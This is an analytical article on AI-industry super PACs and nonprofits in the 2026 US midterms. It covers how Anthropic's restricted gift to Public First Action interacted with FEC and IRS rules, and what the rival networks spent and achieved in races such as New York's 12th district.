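Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that donors are much easier to identify when they give to the super PAC directly. It received $50.1 million from August to December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the report attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Perplex AI gave $100,000 on 22 August, about three months before the GSA announced its agreement with Perplexity. That timing slightly strengthens the company's defence under the contractor ban. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

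Leading the Future is less open about where its money goes. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about this on 5 May against Think Big and American Mission. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) says that each committee reported paying a single company for many different goods and services, and that neither company appeared to be a genuine arm's-length vendor. If so, the reports conceal which firms made the ads, placed them and did the other work.

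The complaint accuses the committees of breaking the law, whereas Transformer accused Public First Action only of inconsistency. It remains an allegation, and the FEC had no quorum to rule on it before the election. The Public First super PACs' reports name separate firms for mail, television production and ad buying, such as ColdSpark and SRCP Media.

Voters deciding how far to trust an ad would probably learn more from knowing who funded it than from knowing which firm bought the airtime. Leading the Future does better by that standard. Payee records matter more to watchdogs, who can use them to check whether a super PAC shares consultants with a campaign it is supposed to be independent of.

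## What the restricted money could pay for

Anthropic's restriction let Public First Action spend the money, $20 million at first and $40 million from July, on almost anything except elections. How much this limited the group's election work depends on which of its ads counted as election ads and how much election work a 501(c)(4) may do with its other money.

### How regulators identify an election ad

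Federal regulators have three tests for election ads, and an ad can meet one without meeting the others. The narrowest is express advocacy, which the FEC uses to decide whether an ad is an independent expenditure. An ad meets this test if it contains words such as "vote for", "re-elect" or "defeat", or a slogan like "Smith for Congress" that can only mean the same thing (the FEC's examples, reproduced by FindLaw). The regulation also covers ads that avoid these words but that a reasonable person could only understand as urging a vote for or against a candidate.

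Advertisers could easily work around a list of words, so in 2002 Congress added a test based mainly on timing. According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, a television or radio ad is an electioneering communication if it identifies a federal candidate, runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state. It doesn't matter whether the ad praises the candidate or mentions the election. For the 2026 general election, the 60-day period began on 4 September.

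The regulation, eCFR's *Electioneering communication*, treats a phrase like "your Congressman" as identifying the candidate. It exempts print, mail, phone calls and the internet, so a group might have to report a video it runs on cable but not the same video on YouTube. Once a group spends more than $10,000 on such ads in a year, it must report them to the FEC within 24 hours. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election 60 Days Out* that the report must also name certain donors, but only those who gave to fund such ads. A company that gave for public education in general would probably not be named.

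The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has the broadest and vaguest test. The Congressional Research Service's *Political Ads* (2012) explains that the IRS considers all the facts and circumstances to decide whether an ad shows a preference for or against a candidate for national, state or local office. An ad can count as campaign activity without telling people how to vote or naming anyone. The IRS is more likely to count an ad if it identifies a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's positions, runs close to an election, mentions voting, or concerns an issue that divides the candidates. It is less likely to count an ad that belongs to a continuing series on the same issue, or that the group timed to an outside event such as a vote in Congress.

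Two IRS examples show that the IRS can classify ads differently based on their circumstances, even if a viewer might barely tell them apart. In both, a group opposed to the death penalty runs a television ad shortly before an election in which the governor is a candidate. The ad mentions the governor's support for the death penalty and asks viewers to contact the governor. In the first example, the IRS calls the ad issue advocacy because the group runs such ads before every scheduled execution, and one execution happens to fall near the election. In the second, the ad asks for a moratorium, and the IRS calls it campaign activity because it isn't part of a series and no execution is due soon.

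No court had ruled on these factors when the Congressional Research Service wrote its report, and some lawyers thought the standard might be unconstitutionally vague. The report also warned that the FEC and the IRS might classify the same ad differently. An independent expenditure always counts as campaign activity for tax purposes, but an electioneering communication may not, and some ads that the IRS would count as campaign activity never have to be reported to the FEC.

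Anthropic's restriction does not mention any of these tests. The July wording, "the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office", most closely matches the tax code's definition of taxable political spending, which covers attempts to influence the election of anyone to "any Federal, State, or local public office". A lawyer may have adapted the tax language. That could explain why the July wording goes further than the contractor ban, even if Anthropic had no special reason to stay out of state and local races. Because the wording is so similar, the IRS test is also the best available guide to what the gifts could pay for, although the parties could have agreed on a stricter definition.

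### The Gottheimer ad

Public First Action itself paid for the ad about Representative Josh Gottheimer. The New York Times reported that what appears to be the same New Jersey campaign cost $300,000 (1.5% of Anthropic's first gift) and was expected to run for several weeks from late February. The ad it described opened with AI-generated women on social media and asked viewers to tell Gottheimer to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams.

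The ad did not meet the FEC's main test for express advocacy, because it contained a request for a phone call, not a vote. The line "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which Transformer quoted, comes closest to express advocacy. But Gottheimer was already in office and could act on the bill, so a viewer could reasonably take the line as encouraging him to do so. The ad was also not an electioneering communication, because New Jersey held its primary in early June and the 30-day period before it did not begin until early May.

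The tax test is less clear-cut. The ad named and praised a candidate, which counts against treating it as an issue ad. But Public First Action ran it more than three months before the primary, its published lines do not mention an election, and it asked Gottheimer to do something that only a member of Congress could do. He was also the Democratic co-chair of a House commission on AI, so there was a good reason to target him unrelated to his re-election. On balance it looks like an issue ad, and Anthropic's gift could probably have paid for it.

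The same ad praising Gottheimer would have been much riskier in May, in the last weeks of his primary, unless Congress was about to vote on the bill. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar case, in which an ad asked people to tell the governor what they thought about "our under-funded schools" without giving the governor's position. The IRS treated it as campaign activity because the group ran it just before an election, no vote on school funding was scheduled, and the governor's opponent had made the subject a campaign issue.

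None of this establishes whose money paid for the ad. Television stations keep public files on issue advertising, but these list the organisation that bought the time and its officers or directors, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Clarifies Political File Rules and Warns of Further Enforcement Action*. A station's file would therefore identify Public First Action but not its donors.

### The Blackburn and Ricketts ads

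Public First Action also paid for the ad about Senator Marsha Blackburn. Neither FEC test applied to it, because Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee in 2026, not for federal office. Federal campaign finance law would even have allowed the group to tell viewers to vote for her, although Tennessee's own rules might then have applied.

For tax purposes, a governor's race counts as much as a Senate race. Axios described an ad for two bills, which suggests issue advocacy, as does the timing, almost six months before the Tennessee primary on 6 August. Bloomberg Government described a campaign to support Blackburn, which suggests campaign activity instead. She was already a champion of the two bills, so there was less reason to lobby her than Gottheimer. An ad that mainly praises her work to Tennesseans looks more like help for her next campaign. The classification would depend on the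 script, especially on whether it included a call to act on the bills. It matters only under the July wording of Anthropic's restriction, since the federal limit described in April would have let the company's money pay for the ad either way.

In late July, Blackburn's lawyers demanded that another group, the American Exceptionalism Institute, withdraw a television ad that called her "queen pharma mama" and attacked a pharmaceutical measure she had sponsored, according to States Newsroom's *Blackburn goes after dark-money group calling her ‘queen pharma mama’* (2026). This ad was also about legislation, but it criticised her by name less than two weeks before her primary, so the IRS would have had far more reason to treat it as campaign activity.

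The Ricketts ads are the easiest to classify. Anthropic's money could not have paid for them because they promoted a candidate through a super PAC. Defending Our Values PAC paid for the ads and reported to the FEC that it spent $262,625 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, all of it before the Nebraska primary, according to Transformer's tracker. A nonprofit could probably have used restricted money for an ad in February asking Nebraskans to call Ricketts about export controls on AI chips, the same subject as the PAC's ads.

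### Ads that name no politician

An ad that argues for a policy and names nobody is usually the safest use of restricted money. The rival network has an organisation for this purpose, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign of issue ads for federal rather than state regulation. If Public First Action ran an opposing ad asking viewers to support strict safety testing of AI models, neither FEC test would cover it, and the IRS would normally regard it as issue advocacy.

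An issue ad could still become campaign activity if it told people to vote based on the issue. In another IRS example, a group runs an ad shortly before a state senate election that argues for mass transit and against highway spending. The ad names no candidate but tells people to use their power "when you go to the polls". The Congressional Research Service thought the IRS would probably count it as campaign activity if the candidates disagreed about transit.

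Anthropic wanted its second gift to draw more attention to AI policy. In most districts, an ad saying that AI safety was important would not have favoured either candidate. But in New York's 12th district, Alex Bores was known for supporting AI regulation, and Leading the Future was attacking him. An ad there in June telling people to vote for AI safety would have pointed to Bores almost as clearly as naming him.

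### What else the group spent on education

Public First Action's largest known advertising project came later and focused on Republicans. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that the project opened with more than $7 million in ads featuring Representative Byron Donalds of Florida and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida. The $15 million project could have used three-quarters of Anthropic's first gift.

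The four politicians were in different legal positions. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so ads praising him in Missouri could hardly have influenced an election that year. Cotton and Moody were running for the Senate, so Public First Action would have had to report television ads about them in their states from 4 September. Donalds was running for governor of Florida, so ads about him were in the same legal position as the Blackburn ad. Axios reported in February that Leading the Future had put $5 million behind his campaign, so both networks were spending money to praise the same candidate.

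The FEC lists Public First Action as a filer of electioneering communications. That is consistent with running ads about federal candidates close to an election, but it does not mean the group broke Anthropic's condition. Restricted money could have paid for an ad about Cotton's position on a bill if the ad was really about the bill, and the group had other donors' money to pay for ads that were not. The Examiner described the project as support for lawmakers who had backed AI safeguards, which could apply to either kind of ad.

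Lobbying is a less visible use of the money, and potentially a large one. Chung's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains that a 501(c)(4) may do an unlimited amount of lobbying, so Anthropic's money could pay people to meet senators about preemption year-round. It could also pay for polls, research and public events, although the group has not published a budget for any of these.

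It is less clear whether the restricted money could pay for the group's candidate questionnaire. Publishing every answer without comment might count as public education, but scoring the answers, or using them to choose whom the super PACs would support, would be election work. The IRS has ruled that an organisation whose primary activity is rating candidates cannot be a 501(c)(4).

### How much election work the nonprofit could do

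The tax code requires 501(c)(4) groups to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, which does not include election work. The IRS interprets "exclusively" as "primarily", so these groups can do some election work, but the limit is imprecise.

The customary limit of one half comes from the ordinary meaning of "primarily" and from practice; Congress never wrote it into law. Bond Case Briefs' *EO training materials suggest 51 percent threshold for social welfare activity* (2014) describes IRS training documents released through a freedom of information request. The documents support the usual advice but are not binding law. In *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020), the IRS refused 501(c)(4) status to a group that devoted most of its direct spending to messages for or against candidates. This shows that the IRS sometimes enforces the limit, but other groups cannot rely on the letter as precedent.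 Transformer thought Public First Action might have to stay well below half.

### When the restriction makes a difference

Suppose that the nonprofit spends all its money in one tax year. Let T be the total and R the part that donors have barred from elections. Its election spending, E, then has two ceilings:

- E cannot exceed T − R, because only unrestricted money can go to elections.
- E must stay below about T/2, because of the tax limit.

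The group can spend no more than half of its money on elections, and it can't spend restricted gifts on them at all. The restriction therefore reduces what the group can spend on elections only if restricted gifts make up more than half of its money.

According to Brad Carson's figures from the spring, Public First Action had received about $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. The group had $30 million of unrestricted money, but the tax limit allowed it to spend only about $25 million on elections. The limit would have been the same if Anthropic's gift had been unrestricted.

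Anthropic's gift would have let Public First Action spend about $10 million more on elections, even though none of Anthropic's money would have gone to a campaign. Without the gift, the group would have had $30 million and could have spent about $15 million of it on elections. With it, the group could spend Anthropic's $20 million and another $5 million on education, and the remaining $25 million on elections.

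The restriction would have reduced what a smaller group could spend on elections. If Public First Action had raised only $30 million including Anthropic's gift, the tax limit would have allowed it to spend about $15 million on elections, but the restriction would have lowered that to $10 million. The group could still have spent more on elections than without the gift, since a nonprofit with only $10 million could spend about $5 million on them.

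By July, Anthropic had committed $40 million. Axios reported that Public First Action claimed a total of more than $80 million by the end of June, so Anthropic's second gift of $20 million would have brought the total to at least $100 million. The table compares these cases with one based on $64.3 million, the smallest total consistent with the filings. That figure assumes that none of the $24.3 million sent to the super PACs by the end of September came from Anthropic.

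| Case, in $ millions | T | R | Election ceiling | Ceiling if Anthropic had set no restriction | Ceiling without Anthropic's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, on Carson's figures | 50 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| A smaller group | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| July, on the claimed total | 100 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Smallest total consistent with the filings | 64.3 | 40 | 24.3 | 32.2 | 12.2 |

If the claimed total is right, the restriction did not change the legal ceiling on the group's election spending. By the end of September, the group had also sent the super PACs only about half of what it could have spent, so something other than the restriction was limiting its election spending. Perhaps it was saving money for October or for later elections, or saw few races worth the cost.

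If the smallest total is correct, the restriction would have reduced what Public First Action could spend on elections by about $8 million. But without Anthropic's gifts, $24.3 million would have been the group's entire budget, so it could not have sent that much to super PACs and remained a 501(c)(4).

Transformer was therefore right that the restriction severely limited what Anthropic's own money could pay for. But that does not mean the restriction reduced the group's total election spending by anything close to $20 million.

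### How far the calculation can be trusted

The exact tax limit doesn't change the result much. If the group's lawyers told it to keep election work below 40% of its spending, the ceiling on a $50 million budget would be $20 million, and restricted gifts would matter only if they totaled more than $30 million. In general, a stricter limit makes a donor's restriction less important, because the group already has to spend more on other work.

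The claimed totals are a bigger source of uncertainty because they may include pledges, or money that went directly to the super PACs. The named individuals gave the super PACs only about $4 million, so counting that money would hardly change the July result. For the restriction to bind in July, the nonprofit's real total would have to be below $80 million, more than $20 million less than the June claim. That would be a large exaggeration, but money announced in politics does not always appear quickly. In March, the pro-Trump AI group Innovation Council Action announced plans to spend $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group.

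Carson's April figure may be too low, because Axios reported it as cash on hand, which would exclude the millions that the nonprofit had already sent to its super PACs. Adding those millions would make the restriction even less likely to limit how the nonprofit spends its money.

Other donors may well have set similar conditions, since some foundations and companies would have their own reasons to keep their money out of campaigns. At a total of $50 million, the group could have accepted another $5 million of restricted money before restricted gifts exceeded half. Each restricted dollar beyond that, within the same total, would have lowered the most it could spend on elections by a dollar.

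The calculation also assumes that the group spends the restricted money in the same tax year, because unspent money does not count as education. To keep $24.3 million of transfers below half of its spending, Public First Action had to spend more than $24.3 million on other work. The Republican project and the New Jersey campaign total $15.3 million, if it spent the full amounts and all of the ads were issue ads. Lobbying, polling, salaries and the Blackburn ad would then have to make up at least another $9 million.

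The tax limit does not apply to a donor who gives directly to a super PAC. If Anthropic could have given $20 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network could have spent that money on elections along with $15 million from the nonprofit's other funds, for a total of $35 million. The restricted gift allowed about $25 million. By this comparison, Anthropic's decision not to fund a super PAC reduced the network's possible election spending by about $10 million, although the contractor ban would have made such a gift illegal.

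### Keeping the money apart

Public First Action could keep Anthropic's money in a separate bank account, or it could use a single account and label each receipt and payment in its books, as many nonprofits do with restricted gifts. Either method would work for ad purchases, because each invoice is normally for one campaign.

Shared costs are harder to assign. Carson helps lead the nonprofit and also leads Jobs and Democracy PAC. The same polls might help both to write an issue ad and to choose a race. If restricted money paid for all staff time while some staff worked on elections, Anthropic would be subsidising election work even if it bought no ads. The usual solution is to keep timesheets and charge each fund for its share. Neither organisation has published its method.

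Tax law gives the nonprofit another reason to keep good records. A 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections owes tax on the smaller of that spending and its net investment income. If it earned $1 million in interest and sent $24 million to super PACs, it would owe tax on the $1 million, or $210,000 at the current corporate rate of 21%. Tax rules reproduced by Tax Notes let such a group set up a fund, separate from its other finances, to receive political contributions and pay for campaign work.

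### Who could enforce the restriction

Anthropic is the most obvious enforcer. If the condition is in a signed agreement, the company could demand an account of the spending, ask for misused money back or sue. It could also refuse to give again. The second gift was a natural time to check how the nonprofit had spent the first, and Anthropic is unlikely to have doubled its contribution if it had found a violation. The second gift is therefore modest evidence that the group had complied until then, but it is not known whether Anthropic checked.

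Anthropic had a strong reason to check how its gift was spent, because any sign that the money had reached a campaign would have raised questions about the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. If Public First Action had ignored a clear written condition, Anthropic's legal risk would still have been fairly small, since the FEC looks at the contractor's purpose in giving. The risk would have been much greater if Anthropic had known about the misuse and done nothing.

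Government agencies would have less direct interest in the condition. The IRS could act if the nonprofit did too much election work in total, but not just because it had broken a promise to a donor. State attorneys general can sometimes intervene when a nonprofit misuses restricted gifts, although they have clearer authority over charities than over advocacy groups. Other donors and the public would normally have no right to sue.

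### What the tax return will show

The nonprofit's annual IRS return, Form 990, will give the first official figures for much of this calculation. If the group uses the calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027, and it can get an extension to November. The form shows total income and spending, and an attached schedule shows how much the group spent on political campaigns and how much it gave to other organisations for that purpose. Anyone can then calculate what share of its spending the group classified as election work.

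The return should also help show whether the restriction made a difference, because its balance sheet normally separates money with donor restrictions from money without them. If the group ended 2026 with plenty of unrestricted money, the restriction did not limit its election spending that year. If it had almost no unrestricted money left but still held millions in restricted money, the restriction probably did limit it. However, the return will not show which donor paid for which ad, so checking whether Anthropic's dollars stayed out of elections would still require the group's internal accounts.

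## Spending and results in the 2026 races

By mid-April, the Public First super PACs had spent $3.48 million, far less than the $50 million in donations that Leading the Future had disclosed or the $125 million it had claimed. In the same week, Axios reported a newer claim of more than $140 million, which included affiliated groups.

The gap in spending alone was much smaller. Around 10 April, Transformer's tracker showed $8.15 million from "pro-innovation" groups and $3.56 million from "pro-safety" groups. By 26 June, pro-safety groups had taken the lead on the tracker, with nearly $28 million to the pro-innovation groups' $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. A single primary in Manhattan accounted for most of the change.

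### What each network spent

The December figures in Transformer's tracker for Public First's two ad-buying super PACs add up to about $26.4 million for federal races.

Leading the Future probably spent about $38 million, some $12 million more than Public First, though its total has to be estimated from several sources. Sledge found in FEC records that the two networks had together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Public First's share was probably about $23 million, because Citation Needed put its spending for the whole cycle at $23.3 million by 22 October and most of that went to primaries. This leaves roughly $28 million for Leading the Future, which then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

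A count from late October gives a similar result once corrected. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million from pro-AI groups and $21 million from AI sceptics. But the article lists Valerie Foushee and Carlos De La Cruz as the only candidates with more than $1 million in support from sceptics. Alex Bores had received more than $10 million, so the count seems to omit the New York primary. Adding that race brings the totals to about $37 million for the pro-AI side and about $40 million for the sceptics. This correction is rough, since the count may also omit other candidates who lost primaries.

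The sceptics' $40 million is well above Public First's $26.4 million because other groups were spending on the same side. One was Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by tech workers and had raised $11.7 million by mid-October (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Another was You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen that focuses mainly on AI regulation. Curi puts the total for AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. That figure includes personal donations, so it isn't directly comparable with totals for super PAC ads.

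### Why the published totals differ

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $23.3 million | Public First super PACs, federal races, to 22 October |
| $26.4 million | Public First super PACs, federal races, to 1 December |
| About $38 million | Leading the Future and its affiliates, federal races (estimate) |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats |
| $110 million | Bloomberg's figure for the fight over AI in the midterms |
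| More than $63 million | Public First's claim about its own spending |

The dates explain only part of the $3.1 million difference between the two Public First totals. The network spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, at least $500,000 of it after 22 October. But the two trackers also seem to disagree about Bores, whose primary ended in June. Citation Needed lists $13.2 million in support for him. Sledge's figures give the same amount, since the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, about $8.1 million of it against him. Stan gives about $15 million, which fits the Transformer total better. An amended report or the ad purchase that a vendor refunded could have caused the discrepancy, but neither tracker explains it.

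The $79 million figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, the Citation Needed project run by the writer Molly White. The two main networks account for about $64 million. The remaining $15 million could plausibly have come from the smaller groups, which include Guardrails Alliance, You Can Push Back and a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future.

Bloomberg's $110 million is $31 million higher. State races and issue ads could explain most of the difference, since neither belongs in a count of independent expenditures on congressional seats. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes both camps' spending on state contests. Leading the Future funded a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026), and Axios had put its commitment at $5 million. Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans and spent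 about $300,000 on its New Jersey ads. These add up to about $20 million, which leaves roughly $11 million unexplained. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, also ran issue ads, which could account for some of the remainder.

Public First's own spending figure is the hardest to check. The group claims more than $63 million, almost $37 million above its reported federal spending, so FEC reports support less than half of the total. The Republican campaign and the New Jersey ads would account for about $15 million of the difference, if the group spent everything it announced. The other $21 million or so would have to be lobbying, polling, staff, state races and further issue ads, none of which the group has itemised. That is possible, because a 501(c)(4) has to spend more on such work than on elections.

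### The New York primary

New York's 12th District covers part of Manhattan and votes heavily Democratic, so the June primary effectively decided who would replace Representative Jerry Nadler. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill. Leading the Future made him its main target in the country.

Between 11 and 27 March, Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, reported four payments totaling about $470,000 for ads against Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending about $261,000 to support him in the first week of April. Both sides spent far more after these early payments. All pro-safety groups combined had spent only $3.56 million by 10 April, including $1.6 million on Foushee in North Carolina, so Public First must have spent at least $11 million of its money for Bores after that date. Most of the spending on its largest campaign therefore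 came after Transformer had reported that Anthropic's gift could not pay for it.

By primary day, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Public First had spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Bores still lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third.

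Bores's loss is weak evidence that $8 million of attacks had more effect than $19 million of support, because Lasher also had other help, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bloomberg's contribution and Leading the Future's spending total about $18 million, almost as much as the AI groups spent supporting Bores. Rogelberg also reports that Lasher was expected to win.

Lasher's victory was a poor result for the industry too. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million opposing a supporter of AI regulation, but Lasher also supported regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" not to expect any influence over how the new member would protect children, jobs and the environment.

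Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, so Calvin had a reason to favor this interpretation. Bores would probably have gained support anyway as voters got to know the candidates, and $19 million of advertising supporting Bores must have helped. Still, the attacks brought Bores national attention. Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat, and when Axios asked about it, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework.

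Both networks also wanted to influence politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to lead a push for regulation without the industry. Public First was promising to support those who did. The result in New York made neither message very convincing. Bores lost to a candidate who held similar views and whom the industry had not attacked. Public First showed that it would spend heavily on an ally, but the spending was not enough for Bores to win.

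### Other races with Public First money

According to Kovacevich, New York's was the only race in which the two sides had fought each other by late June. Elsewhere they mostly chose different contests.

| Candidate | Race | Public First spending | Other tech money reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12 | $13–15 million for | $8.1 million against, from Leading the Future | Lost primary |
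| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4 | $1.6 million for | | Won primary |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35 | $1.5 million for | | Still a candidate on 30 October |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah 3 | $999,000 for | | |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2 | $960,000 for | Over $200,000 for Marques or against the opponent, from crypto groups | Nominated; lost in November |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25 | $857,000 for; $740,000 against Daniel Franzese (R) | | |
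| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma Senate | $808,000 for | | |
| Gabe Evans (R) | Colorado 8 | $600,000 against | $977,000 for the opponent, from You Can Push Back | Lost in November |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for | $13.5 million against the opponent and $350,000 for Ricketts, from crypto groups | Won in November |

The November results for Marques, Evans and Ricketts come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. White's list covers competitive general-election races and does not include Foushee, De La Cruz, Maloy, Singer or Hern. Even if all five won, their victories would be weak evidence of whether Public First could swing a close race in November. Its money could have mattered more in their primaries. In Florida, for example, the network was choosing between two Republicans, and it spent nearly as much attacking Franzese as promoting Singer.

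Ricketts won an unexpectedly hard race, which helped a network that wanted a Republican ally on chip exports. But his victory is hard to credit to Public First, which spent its $263,000 on the primary. Crypto groups then spent about fifty times as much against Dan Osborn, the independent who ran against Ricketts in November. Marques' defeat is also hard to blame on AI. Public First helped Marques in the primary, but the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, kept the seat even though its new boundaries favoured Republicans.

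Of the competitive races in November, Public First has the strongest claim to have helped win the one in Colorado, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Evans. You Can Push Back had already helped Rutinel through the primary. Rutinel also benefited from a very strong national swing to Democrats.

Leading the Future had more early wins, though many were in easy races. In March its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on a candidate named Steinmann, both in Texas. Both won outright, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that this meant their races "were never close". American Mission's ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The network also had at least one early defeat, when Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Think Big supported, lost the 2nd District primary in Illinois.

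### November

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. The Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Any group that had backed Republicans in close races was likely to do badly that night. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost.

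The most expensive of those losses was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, who had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com. By late October a New York Times/Siena poll had the race tied at 48%, in a state that Republicans normally win easily, and Andrews went on to win. Stan reports that Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham. Rouhandeh gives $4.5 million and White nearly $4.1 million, perhaps because they count different groups or periods.

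The industry's money gave Graham's opponents something to attack and may have harmed her. A PAC backing Democrats ran an ad claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign" to avoid regulation. It is impossible to say how many votes she lost as a result.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls South Carolina the only competitive race Leading the Future entered and says that safety PACs "won big". Both statements need some qualification. American Mission also spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana's 1st District. White rated that race competitive, and it was still too close to call the next day. Public First had one clear success in a competitive race in November, and had spent most of its money on a candidate who lost in June. "Won big" better describes another group, Tomorrow Together, which supports regulation of AI and data centers.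 It won all six of its races, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*.

Hashim does not think AI decided many votes for Congress, and Hiscott and Hendrycks call its effect unclear. But when people voted directly on AI data centers, they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports.

### What a win rate leaves out

Public First reportedly backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 (59%) won. This win rate is weak evidence of the group's influence unless one knows how many of the 17 would have won anyway, though it looks respectable for a group that opposed a much richer network.

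The network's candidates won ten of 17 races, or 59%, but how good that result is depends on how competitive the races were. If nine of the candidates ran in safe seats and won, the network would have won only one of its eight difficult races. If all 17 races were close, ten wins would be a good result, particularly for a group that supported several Republicans in a Democratic year.

White's *Election results* sorts races by forecasters' ratings. It counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. The other races are rated likely or solid for one side, and White treats money spent on the favourite in them as backing a probable winner. White counts crypto and AI groups together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Across those twelve races, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing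 side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Crypto groups spent over $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, so those totals reflect crypto far more than AI and shouldn't be used to judge Public First or Leading the Future. The method is still useful, most clearly for Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC. Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

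White calls the practice "back the winners". A group gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty to the industry and raises the group's win rate. The donations may make members of Congress more willing to listen, but they don't show that the group can change who gets elected.

Most of the $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats, according to WIRED. Sledge calculated at the end of October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

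Even the results of close races are weak evidence, because nobody knows what would have happened without the ads. Andrews might have won by more or by less if Leading the Future had stayed out of South Carolina.

### Why Leading the Future spent less than expected

Axios reported in July that Leading the Future had $31.5 million after sending $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. The network's biggest spending did not come after that report, although Axios had suggested it might, and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

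One reason was that its cause had become unpopular. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI systems "that no one asked for". Candidates in close races had good reason to avoid the industry's help, as Graham's experience showed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

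The network also lost a planned second donation of $25 million from Greg Brockman, who withdrew it partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to Curi. A group that expects less income has more reason to save, but the withdrawal doesn't explain the unspent $20 million.

Leading the Future gave Curi a different account of its strategy. It said an AI law would need 60 Senate votes, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Donating to safe incumbents in both parties makes more sense for a group that wants votes in Congress, whoever controls it, than for one trying to defeat supporters of regulation, which is what Public First's donors had feared Leading the Future would do.

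Fear of Public First probably had little effect on Leading the Future's spending. If Transformer's April report had made Public First look weak, Leading the Future might have become more aggressive. It did spend at least $2.4 million more against Bores after 10 April, judging by how much of its earlier spending had gone to other races. But any campaign would spend more as a June primary approached, and the network became more cautious afterwards.

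### How the April warning held up

The networks' spending totals partly support Irwin's warning that pro-safeguard candidates would be outgunned. Leading the Future spent roughly $38 million on federal races and Public First spent about $26 million, but the two sides spent about the same once the other pro-safety groups are included.

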